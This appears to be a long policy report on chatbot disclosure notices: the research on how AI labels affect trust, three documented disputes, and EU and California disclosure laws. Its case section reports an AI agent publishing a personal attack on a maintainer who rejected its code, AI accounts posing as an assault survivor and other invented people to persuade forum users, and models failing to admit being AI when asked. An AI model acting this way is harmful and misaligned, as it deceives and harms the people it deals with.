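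This notice may have worked where the warnings about flattery didn't because it quoted a hidden plan by an outside campaign. The warnings described a general tendency, and people readily believe that flattery works on others but not on themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't affect. Both explanations are guesses, since the experiments differed in topic, bot and outcome.

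Even here, the calibration test is inconclusive, because the campaign's bot argued with facts and evidence, and some of what people resisted may have been true. People clearly did understand the situation better, because they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them.

The instructions also affected blame. Participants who read them found the campaign's methods less acceptable than participants who saw only the AI label did, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The AI label alone had no such effect. So "Sam is an AI assistant" may do little to direct a customer's criticism to the shop, although she learns from it that there is no employee called Sam to blame.

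In the coat example, the most useful notice would say how often Sam is wrong. If the customer read "Sam gets four in ten refund questions wrong", she would spend $15 on checking instead of accepting an expected loss of $40, which saves her $25. "Sam is an AI assistant" would save her the same amount only if she already knew roughly how often this bot is wrong.

### Employees behind the bot and AI behind the employee

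In a hybrid service, where a chatbot and employees share the work, the shop can also tell customers that people are involved. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues found that customers who learned this wrote in a style better suited to a human reader, even though software was often the first to read their messages. The chatbot could then handle fewer requests by itself, and the employees had more work.

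An employee might instead disclose that AI helped to write a reply. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested such disclosures in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosure reduced trust by 16% for a professor, 18% for a firm that used AI in its advertisements and 20% for a designer. Their follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss to a chain of impressions in which the person's way of working seems unusual, then less committed, then less authentic.

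Advertising shows a similar pattern. MediaCat UK reports a 2026 analysis of eight studies in which AI labels lowered advertisements' click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points. People took the label as a sign of low effort and assumed the product was poor too. The analysis covers advertisements, not conversations, so it is weak evidence of how a customer would treat Sam.

These penalties fall on people who disclose their AI use, while those who keep quiet avoid them unless someone finds out. According to the University of Arizona, exposure also reduces trust more than disclosure does. Suppose that disclosing AI use reduces a customer's trust in an employee by 18% and that exposure would reduce it by 30% (an invented figure). Keeping quiet then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%. The chance is often much lower than that because customers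 are poor at guessing who used AI. If nobody checks, a voluntary disclosure rule will mostly penalise honest people. The researchers don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes normal.

### Repeated reminders in companion chatbots

Users of companion chatbots know from the start that they are talking to software, yet some laws require the bot to keep reminding them. New York requires a reminder every three hours. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo say these laws assume that people who remember what the bot is will become less attached to it, and argue that the evidence doesn't support this.

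The formula for a notice's effect gives one reason for doubt, because p_H is already about zero and users learn nothing new from the reminder. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes users who know that the bot can't care for them but still feel connected to it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding in someone strengthens attachment, a reminder could even deepen users' attachment to the chatbot.

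A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person may also hurt someone lonely who has just found comfort in talking to it. The two researchers fear that this could make isolated users feel more alone and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional, and want to know when a bot should pause its reminders.

Their paper is an opinion piece, and apparently no randomised trial has tested repeated reminders in companion chatbots. The nearest evidence is indirect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat didn't reduce the feeling of being understood, but the experiment covered only a single conversation with an unfamiliar bot. *Beyond the Assigned Label*, a study of a mental health chatbot, also found no significant differences between labels, but it didn't check whether the labels had changed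 what users believed. The arguments for and against reminders therefore both rest mainly on theory.

### Whether a warning frees the adviser to mislead

These trials all measure how a notice affects the person who reads it, but it may also affect whoever gives it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the classic evidence, from human advisers with a conflict of interest. In its experiment, one participant estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. An adviser with better information suggested a figure, but some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Only some estimators learned about this incentive.

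Estimators who knew about the advisers' conflict of interest still didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the estimator has been warned, or they may exaggerate strategically to offset the discount they expect the warning to produce.

Disclosure leaves the estimator worse off whenever it increases the adviser's exaggeration by more than it increases her discount. As an invented example, suppose the jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20 and the estimator takes off $1, so her estimate of $19 is $4 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and she takes off $3, so her estimate of $21 is $6 too high.

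People discount too little partly because a number is hard to ignore. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which people turned the last digits of their phone numbers into a date and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated. Their guesses moved towards a date they knew was meaningless. A customer who has read "sixty days" may find that figure similarly hard to ignore, whatever the banner above it says.

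Later experiments had mixed results. In some, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect, when clients could punish them, or when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers knew a narrow range for the true value, so a figure outside it was plainly a lie. In medicine and finance, an adviser can usually claim, often sincerely, to have believed the advice. This is a good reply for vague advice, but a returns deadline is a definite fact, and a customer who loses her refund soon finds out that she was told the wrong one. The shop's position is therefore closer to the experiments in which disclosure helped, provided that customers can complain and other shoppers hear of it. However, Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping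 a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect.

Showing people unbiased advice next to biased advice is a partial remedy. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that this helped people discount the biased advice. A shop could show the relevant line of its returns policy beside Sam's answer, which would also cut the customer's $15 cost of checking to almost nothing.

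With a bot, the party that might feel licensed is the deployer. A manager who has posted "Sam is an AI and can make mistakes" may feel less need to look for old returns pages. Suppose that before the notice every customer takes the bot for a person, doesn't check, and loses $40 on average per answer. After the notice, a share f of customers check at a cost of $15, but the shop takes less care and the bot's accuracy slips from 60% to 50%, so those who don't check lose $50. The average cost is

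15f + 50(1 − f) = 50 − 35f

This is below $40 only if f is more than about 29%. If fewer customers act on the notice, it leaves customers as a group worse off, and the loss falls entirely on those who didn't check.

None of the AI trials above tests whether this happens, because they kept the bot the same whatever people were told. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr even made sure that the server running their bot had no record of which notice each participant had seen. That design is right for measuring how readers respond, but it rules out any change in the deployer's conduct. The closest AI research concerns creative work. Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity* describes a study of whether people's own contribution weakens when they know in advance that others will learn they used generative AI. Researchers could test deployers directly by telling a random half of a group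 of shop managers that customers will see a warning, giving all the managers the same faulty bot to prepare, and counting the errors each half leaves in.

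## Cases in which someone had to answer for the confusion

In a real dispute, unlike an experiment, someone has to decide who should make up for a bot's mistake. Three disputes are documented well enough to show how that happened. They involve an airline whose chatbot misstated its refund rules, researchers who ran AI accounts on a debate forum, and an anonymous person whose AI agent attacked a volunteer programmer. For each, we can ask what the affected people thought they were dealing with, who was behind it, who got the blame, and who paid or apologised.

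### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent the next three months emailing the airline without success.

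*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is close to the coat example, except that nobody seems to have mistaken the bot for a person. The decision notes that both sides implicitly agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. The case shows who pays for a bot's mistake when nobody disputes that it was a bot.

When Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chat in February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline also says it provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt says they did not accept. But the airline would not refund the difference in fares.

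Air Canada argued before the tribunal, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. That famous phrase is his reading of the argument, not a quotation from the airline. He rejected the argument because a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on it, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat.

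As the decision records it, Air Canada's argument covered human staff as well as bots. If it had succeeded, a passenger misled by an employee would also have lost. Rivers could therefore reject the argument without deciding whether a machine can be responsible for anything.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. A customer making such a claim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost something as a result. Air Canada's best argument was that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable because the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another.

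On Rivers's reasoning, a customer who trusts a bot more than a calibrated user would may still be relying on it reasonably, because nothing on the site tells her how often it is wrong. The customer in the coat example would probably recover her $100 on the same reasoning. If every misled customer made such a claim, the shop would bear the cost of the bot's errors instead of the customers, and the shop is also the party that can fix the bot.

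Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. His reasons contain two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$670.88. Moffatt won fifteen months after the chat.

A better-prepared company might have had a stronger defence. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A company with test records showing very few errors could have argued that it had taken such care. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but failed to produce the relevant ones. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar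 cases to follow. The decision is good evidence that such a claim can succeed, but much weaker evidence of what a higher court would do.

### Invented people on a debate forum

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies there and measure whether they changed anyone's mind. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posed as people including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used a separate AI system to infer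 details such as users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their old posts, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The users had good reason to think they were arguing with other people, because the forum's rules banned both automated accounts and undisclosed AI. Someone who replied to the "survivor" would have falsely believed that a person had written the comment and that this person had lived through an assault. Only the first belief concerns bots, since a student who typed the same invented story by hand would have deceived readers just as badly about the assault. Willison notes that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so people did have some part in them.

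Willison also recalls that Meta's AI once posted in a Facebook group that it had a child in New York City's gifted programme. Meta had clearly labelled the post as coming from its AI, so readers could work out that the child didn't exist. The claim was still false, though, and labelling a bot doesn't by itself stop it from inventing personal details.

The moderators learned who was behind the accounts because the researchers told them. Ho (2025) reports that the message arrived as "part of a disclosure step" in the study. Reddit says it didn't know about the experiment until it was over. So although the forum had strict rules against bots and Reddit had the technical means to look for them, the moderators depended on the researchers to disclose the accounts.

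The researchers and their university took the blame. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. According to Sharwood, a reporter for *The Register*, they also alleged that the researchers had changed the experiment after the ethics board approved it, without seeking another review. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and its chief legal officer described it as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as BGR reports. The company banned the accounts and issued formal legal demands. Three other researchers, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that the experiment was unquestionably unethical.

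The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the decision in the same statement, citing the subject's importance to society. The moderators answered that nobody needed to experiment on people who hadn't consented, and pointed to a study in which OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. By late April 2025 it stood by its approval but had warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

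In Bovens's terms, the moderators acted as the forum that demands an explanation, on behalf of 3.8 million members who mostly couldn't have known there was anything to explain. They got an explanation but couldn't impose much of a penalty, because banning the accounts had little effect on the researchers once they had collected their data. The university had real power over the researchers, but it had approved the experiment and was therefore partly judging its own conduct.

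None of these responses compensated the users, and it is hard to say what they could have claimed. Moffatt could calculate his loss by subtracting one fare from another. Someone who had confided in an invented survivor would have no such figure, and someone who had lost an argument to a bot might have lost nothing, or even have gained a better opinion. The damage to the forum is easier to see, because its members now have a reason to doubt strangers with painful stories, most of whom are telling the truth. This is the harm Dennett feared from counterfeit people.

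### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. In February 2026 Shambaugh closed a request from "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent on the code-sharing site GitHub, to change the code. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to act online with little supervision.

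MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, but Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he wasn't sure at first. The account's 59 hours of unbroken activity later persuaded him, since no person could do that by hand. But the attack took up only an hour or two of that time, so somebody could have stepped in just to order it.

After the operator came forward anonymously, Shambaugh wrote that there was a 75% chance the agent had written the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance there was no agent, only a person posing as one. The quick succession of long posts and the difference in style between the agent and the operator favour the first explanation. But no outsider has seen the operator's messages to the agent, and the operator has an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved.

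The usual deception is a bot posing as a person, but people also pose as bots, and this may not be rare among agents' accounts. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, came from humans posing as bots, though some of them may only have been prompting their agents. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a person more than an AI in the same role, so someone who wants to insult a stranger has a motive to pose as a bot, since they may be blamed less.

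A human set things in motion under all three explanations, so someone was responsible, though Shambaugh didn't know who. He thinks the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to everyone else, because targeted harassment has become easy either way. He is right about the danger, but how much blame the operator deserves depends heavily on which explanation is true. Letting an agent publish anything is careless rather than malicious, as ordering a smear would be. The carelessness became harder to excuse once the operator knew about the attack and kept the agent running for six more days.

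The operator's statement described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. It included the agent's personality file, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down", but also told it not to be an asshole. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and on hearing of the bad reception had told the agent only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The agent had already posted its own apology but left the attack online.

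This was a more detailed explanation than Moffatt got from Air Canada, but Shambaugh could not question its author or check most of it, and the author faced no formal consequences. Bovens would say that such a person is only providing information. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. One company's records would therefore not have been enough to establish what happened.

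Shambaugh told Weiss that to find the operator, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and perhaps continue from there. He had found a few clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. He doesn't think the post was libellous, so he might have had no claim even if the operator had been named. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, and the account soon went quiet.

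Some people blamed Shambaugh. In his second post, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the attack. He told Weiss that some of the damaging parts were technically true but would be bad only if the author were a person. How guilty he looks therefore depends partly on whether the reader pictures a human discriminated against for belonging to the wrong class of person or a bot turned away under a project rule.

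In the comments under his posts, one reader accused another of being an AI agent. A reply under the accused reader's name called this defamation. It admitted that AI had generated the earlier comment but insisted that a human was behind it.

### What a known name changes

The technology site Ars Technica covered the same affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guessed that a reporter had used an AI tool that couldn't open his blog and made up plausible quotes instead. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. In both cases AI-generated text about Shambaugh was published without proper checks, but the article came from a named publisher with editorial rules and readers to lose. The comparison is imperfect, because a false quotation is also much easier to prove and correct than an unfair attack.

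| Case | What people took the source for | How the party behind it became known | What the affected people got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A chatbot, apparently | It was the airline's own website | C$812.02 |
| r/changemyview | Fellow members | The researchers told the moderators | An apology with a defence attached |
| MJ Rathbun | An AI agent, after some doubt | An anonymous statement, with no name | A conditional apology |
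| Ars Technica | Shambaugh himself | It was a named publication | A withdrawal and an admission |

People's beliefs about whether they were dealing with a human or a bot don't correspond to the outcomes they got. Moffatt and Shambaugh both dealt with what they took to be software, but only Moffatt received any money. It seems to matter more whether the affected person can name a deployer and take it to a body that can order a remedy. Moffatt could do both, the Reddit moderators could only name the deployer, and Shambaugh could do neither. But Moffatt was also the only one with a financial loss to prove, and four episodes are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

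The table also treats each harm as a single event caused by one party. *The AI agent that bit back*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues that liability for a particular act is no longer the only problem, because damage can build up slowly across platforms. The fabricated quotations support this, since Ars Technica could withdraw its own article but not the attack that prompted it, and the operator couldn't control what Ars Technica published.

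Disputes like these are a poor guide to how often anyone is held to account. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued C$880 for over a year, which few people would do for a $100 coat. The Reddit experiment came to light because the academics who ran it planned to publish and messaged the moderators. A political campaign using the same bots would not have told them. Shambaugh had the technical knowledge to recognise an agent and a blog where he could describe it, and he says he was lucky.

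Identifiable deployers are also easier to report on. Suppose that bots harm 2,000 people, half of them through identifiable deployers and half through anonymous ones. If the news covers one in 100 cases from the first group and one in 1,000 from the second, it will report ten cases with an identifiable deployer and one without. A reader of the news would conclude that victims can find the responsible party 91% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

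If a bot convinces people that it is human, a case about the confusion may never arise. None of these disputes involves a customer who mistook a bot for an employee, lost money and blamed the employee. If the shop in the coat example refunded such a customer without mentioning the software, it would record the complaint as one about staff.

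## Disclosure laws and their effect on liability

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required most bots to identify themselves as AI. California passed a narrower rule in 2018 and in January 2027 will add a right to reach a human employee. These laws establish what a company must tell its customers, but not whether a customer who has read the notice must bear the loss when the bot is wrong.

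### The European duty to inform

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act places the duty to disclose on the "provider" of an AI system, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the coat shop is the provider if it built Sam itself and runs it under its own name. If the shop uses a supplier's finished chatbot without modifying it, the supplier is the provider and must design the bot so that every shop's customers learn what it is. Shops that merely use a system have other duties under Article 50, such as labelling deepfakes.

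Customers must be told clearly that they are dealing with a bot, no later than their first interaction with it, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The Commission thinks one prominent notice at the start is usually enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions. Some researchers fear, however, that reminders could hurt lonely users of companions. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word like "assistant" or a general banner saying that the website uses AI. The bot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, which many models failed to do in tests.

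The provider doesn't have to give a notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It covers a code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use, but not a helpdesk chatbot, because users may take its replies for a person's. Sam therefore needs a notice even if most customers have already guessed that they're talking to an AI.

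In a hybrid service, an employee can send a software-drafted reply without labelling it if they have properly reviewed it. Messages that the bot sends by itself need a notice, even if an employee could have stepped in.

The law exempts bots legally authorised for criminal investigations, as well as systems built and used solely for scientific research. If the Reddit experiment had taken place under this law, the researchers might not have had to label their accounts, though research ethics rules would still have applied.

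A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small shop with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000, but neither fine would reimburse the customer's $100.

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the law firm William Fry still expects the guidelines to shape what regulators look for from the start.

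The notice is poorly suited to the purpose the Commission gives it, which is to help people calibrate their trust in AI and avoid relying on it too much. In several of the trials described earlier, a plain AI label had no detectable effect on what people believed or did. The customer needs to know how often Sam is wrong to decide whether to check the returns policy, and Article 50(1) doesn't require anyone to tell her.

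### California's BOT Act

California's BOT Act of 2018 covers far fewer conversations. Under its main provision, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* reproduces, a person who uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California breaks the law only if three conditions hold:

- The person intends to mislead the other party about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the other party about the content of the communication.
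- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes liability under this provision.

The coat shop would not have broken the law even without a notice. It may have wanted customers to take Sam for a person, but it didn't know that the sixty-day answer was wrong, so it didn't knowingly deceive anyone about the content. The researchers who ran the Reddit accounts probably wouldn't have broken it either, because they weren't selling anything or trying to influence a vote. The law applies to a deployer who uses fake customers to praise a product it knows is faulty, but somebody still has to prove what the deployer knew and intended.

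In 2025 California legislators tried to remove these conditions with AB 410, which would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked. The bill also proposed an express enforcement mechanism, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025). The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes this mechanism as a new civil penalty. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The law still included the condition of intent in June 2026, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) summarised it.

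### A right to reach a person

That summary appears in the committee's analysis of a different bill, AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its notice rule, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), doesn't depend on intent. A business may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and it must disclose the bot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

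The larger change lets customers ask for a human during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep the total waiting time under an hour. Hospitals' health care communications and consumer reporting agencies are exempt, as are some regulated telecommunications and water services.

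Unlike a notice, an employee can explain the refusal, look into what Sam said, and perhaps approve the refund. In Bovens's terms, the customer gets someone who can give an account, though the employee may have no power to change the decision and may take the blame for a bot she doesn't control. The law also doesn't prevent her from reading out answers that software wrote.

The right is less useful for checking a simple fact. With the first set of figures from the coat example, a customer loses an average of $40 if she relies on the bot, and an average of $10 plus the cost of waiting if she asks an employee. Looking up the policy costs her $15, so asking an employee is the better choice only if the wait costs her less than $5. But once the shop has refused the refund, she has a dispute that no policy page can resolve, and talking to a person is worth much more to her.

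Few customers may be willing to wait long for a person. In a company's survey of 594 consumers, cited in the Senate committee's analysis, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. A business could therefore meet the 15-minute limit and still lose most of the people who asked for a human.

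Texas may adopt a simpler notice rule. State agencies there must already tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, and House Bill 914 would require businesses to do the same, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. Representative Suleman Lalani filed the bill ahead of the 2027 legislative session. If it passes as filed, it will take effect on 1 September 2027.

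### Whether a notice shifts the loss to the customer

Suppose the shop labels Sam clearly, Sam still tells the customer that she has sixty days, and the shop points to the label when it refuses the refund. None of the three disclosure laws in Europe and California gives the shop a general defence. Disclosure under the BOT Act protects a deployer only from liability under that section. AB 1609 leaves a business's duties under other laws in place. In Europe, complying with Article 50 doesn't show that a company's use of AI is lawful, and the ban on misleading commercial practices still applies. The shop would therefore have to find a defence in ordinary contract law or tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), where it could try four.

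**Contract disclaimers.** The shop could include a term saying that it isn't bound by anything its chatbot says. General contract law often lets a business limit what it owes, but applying this to chatbot errors rests on argument. Consumer law can also restrict such terms, so the result will depend on the wording and the place. *Moffatt* offers the shop little help, since Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing the relevant ones. Labelling Sam as a bot isn't a disclaimer, because a customer can know that Sam is a bot without agreeing to give up a refund. In Europe, the shop would need a separate disclosure as well as the disclaimer, because a disclosure in the terms and conditions doesn't satisfy Article 50.

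Under the doctrine of **assumption of risk**, someone who knowingly and freely accepts a danger may lose the right to sue over it, like a spectator who sits where balls fly into the crowd. The shop could argue by analogy that a customer who chats with a labelled bot accepts that it may be wrong, but nothing in the disclosure laws supports this. The argument is weak if the label gives no idea of how often the bot errs, because the customer can't accept a risk whose size only the shop knows. She also doesn't choose freely if the bot is the only way to contact the shop. California's new right to ask for a human could therefore work against customers, because a shop can say that the customer was free to use it and preferred the bot.

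**Comparative fault.** The shop could admit some fault but argue that the customer was careless too. Of the four defences, this one has the firmest general basis, because American states have established rules for reducing a victim's compensation. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these rules vary in severity. Under comparative negligence, she loses a portion of her compensation equal to her share of the fault. A modified version works the same way, except that she recovers nothing if her share reaches 50%. Under contributory negligence, she recovers nothing if she is at fault at all. The table shows how much of her $100 she would recover.

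| Customer's share of the fault | Comparative negligence | Modified, with a 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 20% | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| 50% | $50 | $0 | $0 |

These rules apply once a court has found the customer at fault. It is still debatable whether believing a labelled bot counts as fault. Mock jurors sometimes shifted the AI's share of the blame to victims and users, but that experiment didn't test whether a notice made them do so more.

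Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect everything she is owed from any one of them. This would help a victim when part of the blame falls on a user who can't pay. It wouldn't help the coat customer if the blame fell on her, because her own share of the blame reduces what she is owed.

Under the 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's AI Act, courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Nguyen and colleagues note that this applies only to antidiscrimination claims over consequential decisions that automated technology materially influenced. If a rejected applicant won $100,000 and the court put 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the deployer, their shares would be $30,000 and $70,000. The rule doesn't cover claims over a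 wrong returns deadline, and it doesn't support the idea that a notice shifts fault to the user. In other cases, developers and deployers can often decide by contract who bears the losses.

**Unreasonable reliance.** A customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation must show that she reasonably relied on the statement. The shop could argue that nobody should rely on a bot without checking. This is the only one of the four defences that *Moffatt* tested directly, and Air Canada lost. For now, the decision supports the customer, though it doesn't bind higher courts or record whether the passenger knew during the chat that no employee was involved.

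The Commission reasons that the notice exists so that people can avoid overreliance. But if the notice leaves out the bot's error rate, a company can't use it to show that a customer who read it and relied fully on the bot should have checked the answer. In the coat example, checking costs the customer $15 and a wrong answer costs her $100, so checking is worthwhile only if the bot is wrong more than 15% of the time. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she is sensible to trust it, whether or not it is labeled as a bot.

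A more specific warning, such as "Sam gets four in ten refund questions wrong" above the chat window, would help the shop argue that a customer who didn't check was careless. But it would also prove that the shop knew how bad its bot was and kept using it, which is strong evidence of the shop's own negligence. The shop would probably be safest showing the returns policy beside each answer, because a customer who can check that easily has less excuse for not checking and is less likely to lose her money.

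### Enforcement so far

Article 50 has applied for only four months, too short a time to judge it by its fines. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. In Ireland, for example, enforcement falls to several existing regulators, with a new national AI office to coordinate them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office has a limited role, mainly where one company provides both the system and the underlying model.

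Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to these authorities, but a customer who mistakes a bot for a person has no reason to suspect one. Regulators who rely on complaints will therefore tend to catch clumsy bots and miss convincing ones. They could also check cheaply for themselves by contacting companies as customers and asking, "Are you human?" The tests in which many models failed to disclose that they were AI took place in a laboratory before the duty applied, and did not use shops' finished bots. Repeating them on live services would show whether the law has changed anything.

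California's human-agent law isn't in force yet, but software suppliers are preparing for it. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs to humans into their AI products, and that Zendesk has stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes. Businesses will therefore be able to buy software that helps them comply, but they may not hire enough people to answer customers.

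Only public prosecutors can enforce the California law, but customers keep any claims they have under other laws. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The larger amount is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a business misled 1,000 customers and a court counted each of them separately, the maximum would be $5,000 + 999 × $10,000 = $9,995,000. If the court treated the unlabelled bot as a single violation, the maximum would be $5,000, and a company might find it cheaper to pay than to hire staff.

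### Deployers who stay anonymous

These rules work best on companies that can be identified, found and made to pay. The California Assembly committee conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots. It hoped that people would learn from everyone else's notices how common bots are, and become more careful.

Disclosure notices could also lead people to trust unlabelled bots more. Suppose that 40 of every 100 counterparts are bots and that honest deployers label 36 of them. Only 4 of the 64 unlabelled counterparts, or about 6%, would then be bots, so people would have good reason to assume that an unlabelled counterpart was a person. But those 4 would include the scammers' bots, and the scammers would benefit from the trust that other deployers' labels had created.

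A label also does little for a victim who already knows she is dealing with a bot. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, and Shambaugh still couldn't find out who was running it. The Commission has recognized this problem and takes the view that an AI agent must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for. This goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which mentions only interaction with an AI system, so a court might not accept it.

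Even if courts accept it, the duty falls on the agent's provider. A provider can program an agent to name its operator but may be unable to tell whether the operator has entered a real name. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, though the provider's duties remain. Platforms could help because they hold account records, but the AI Act doesn't treat a platform that only carries other people's AI content as a deployer, and the BOT Act imposes no duty on those who run online platforms.

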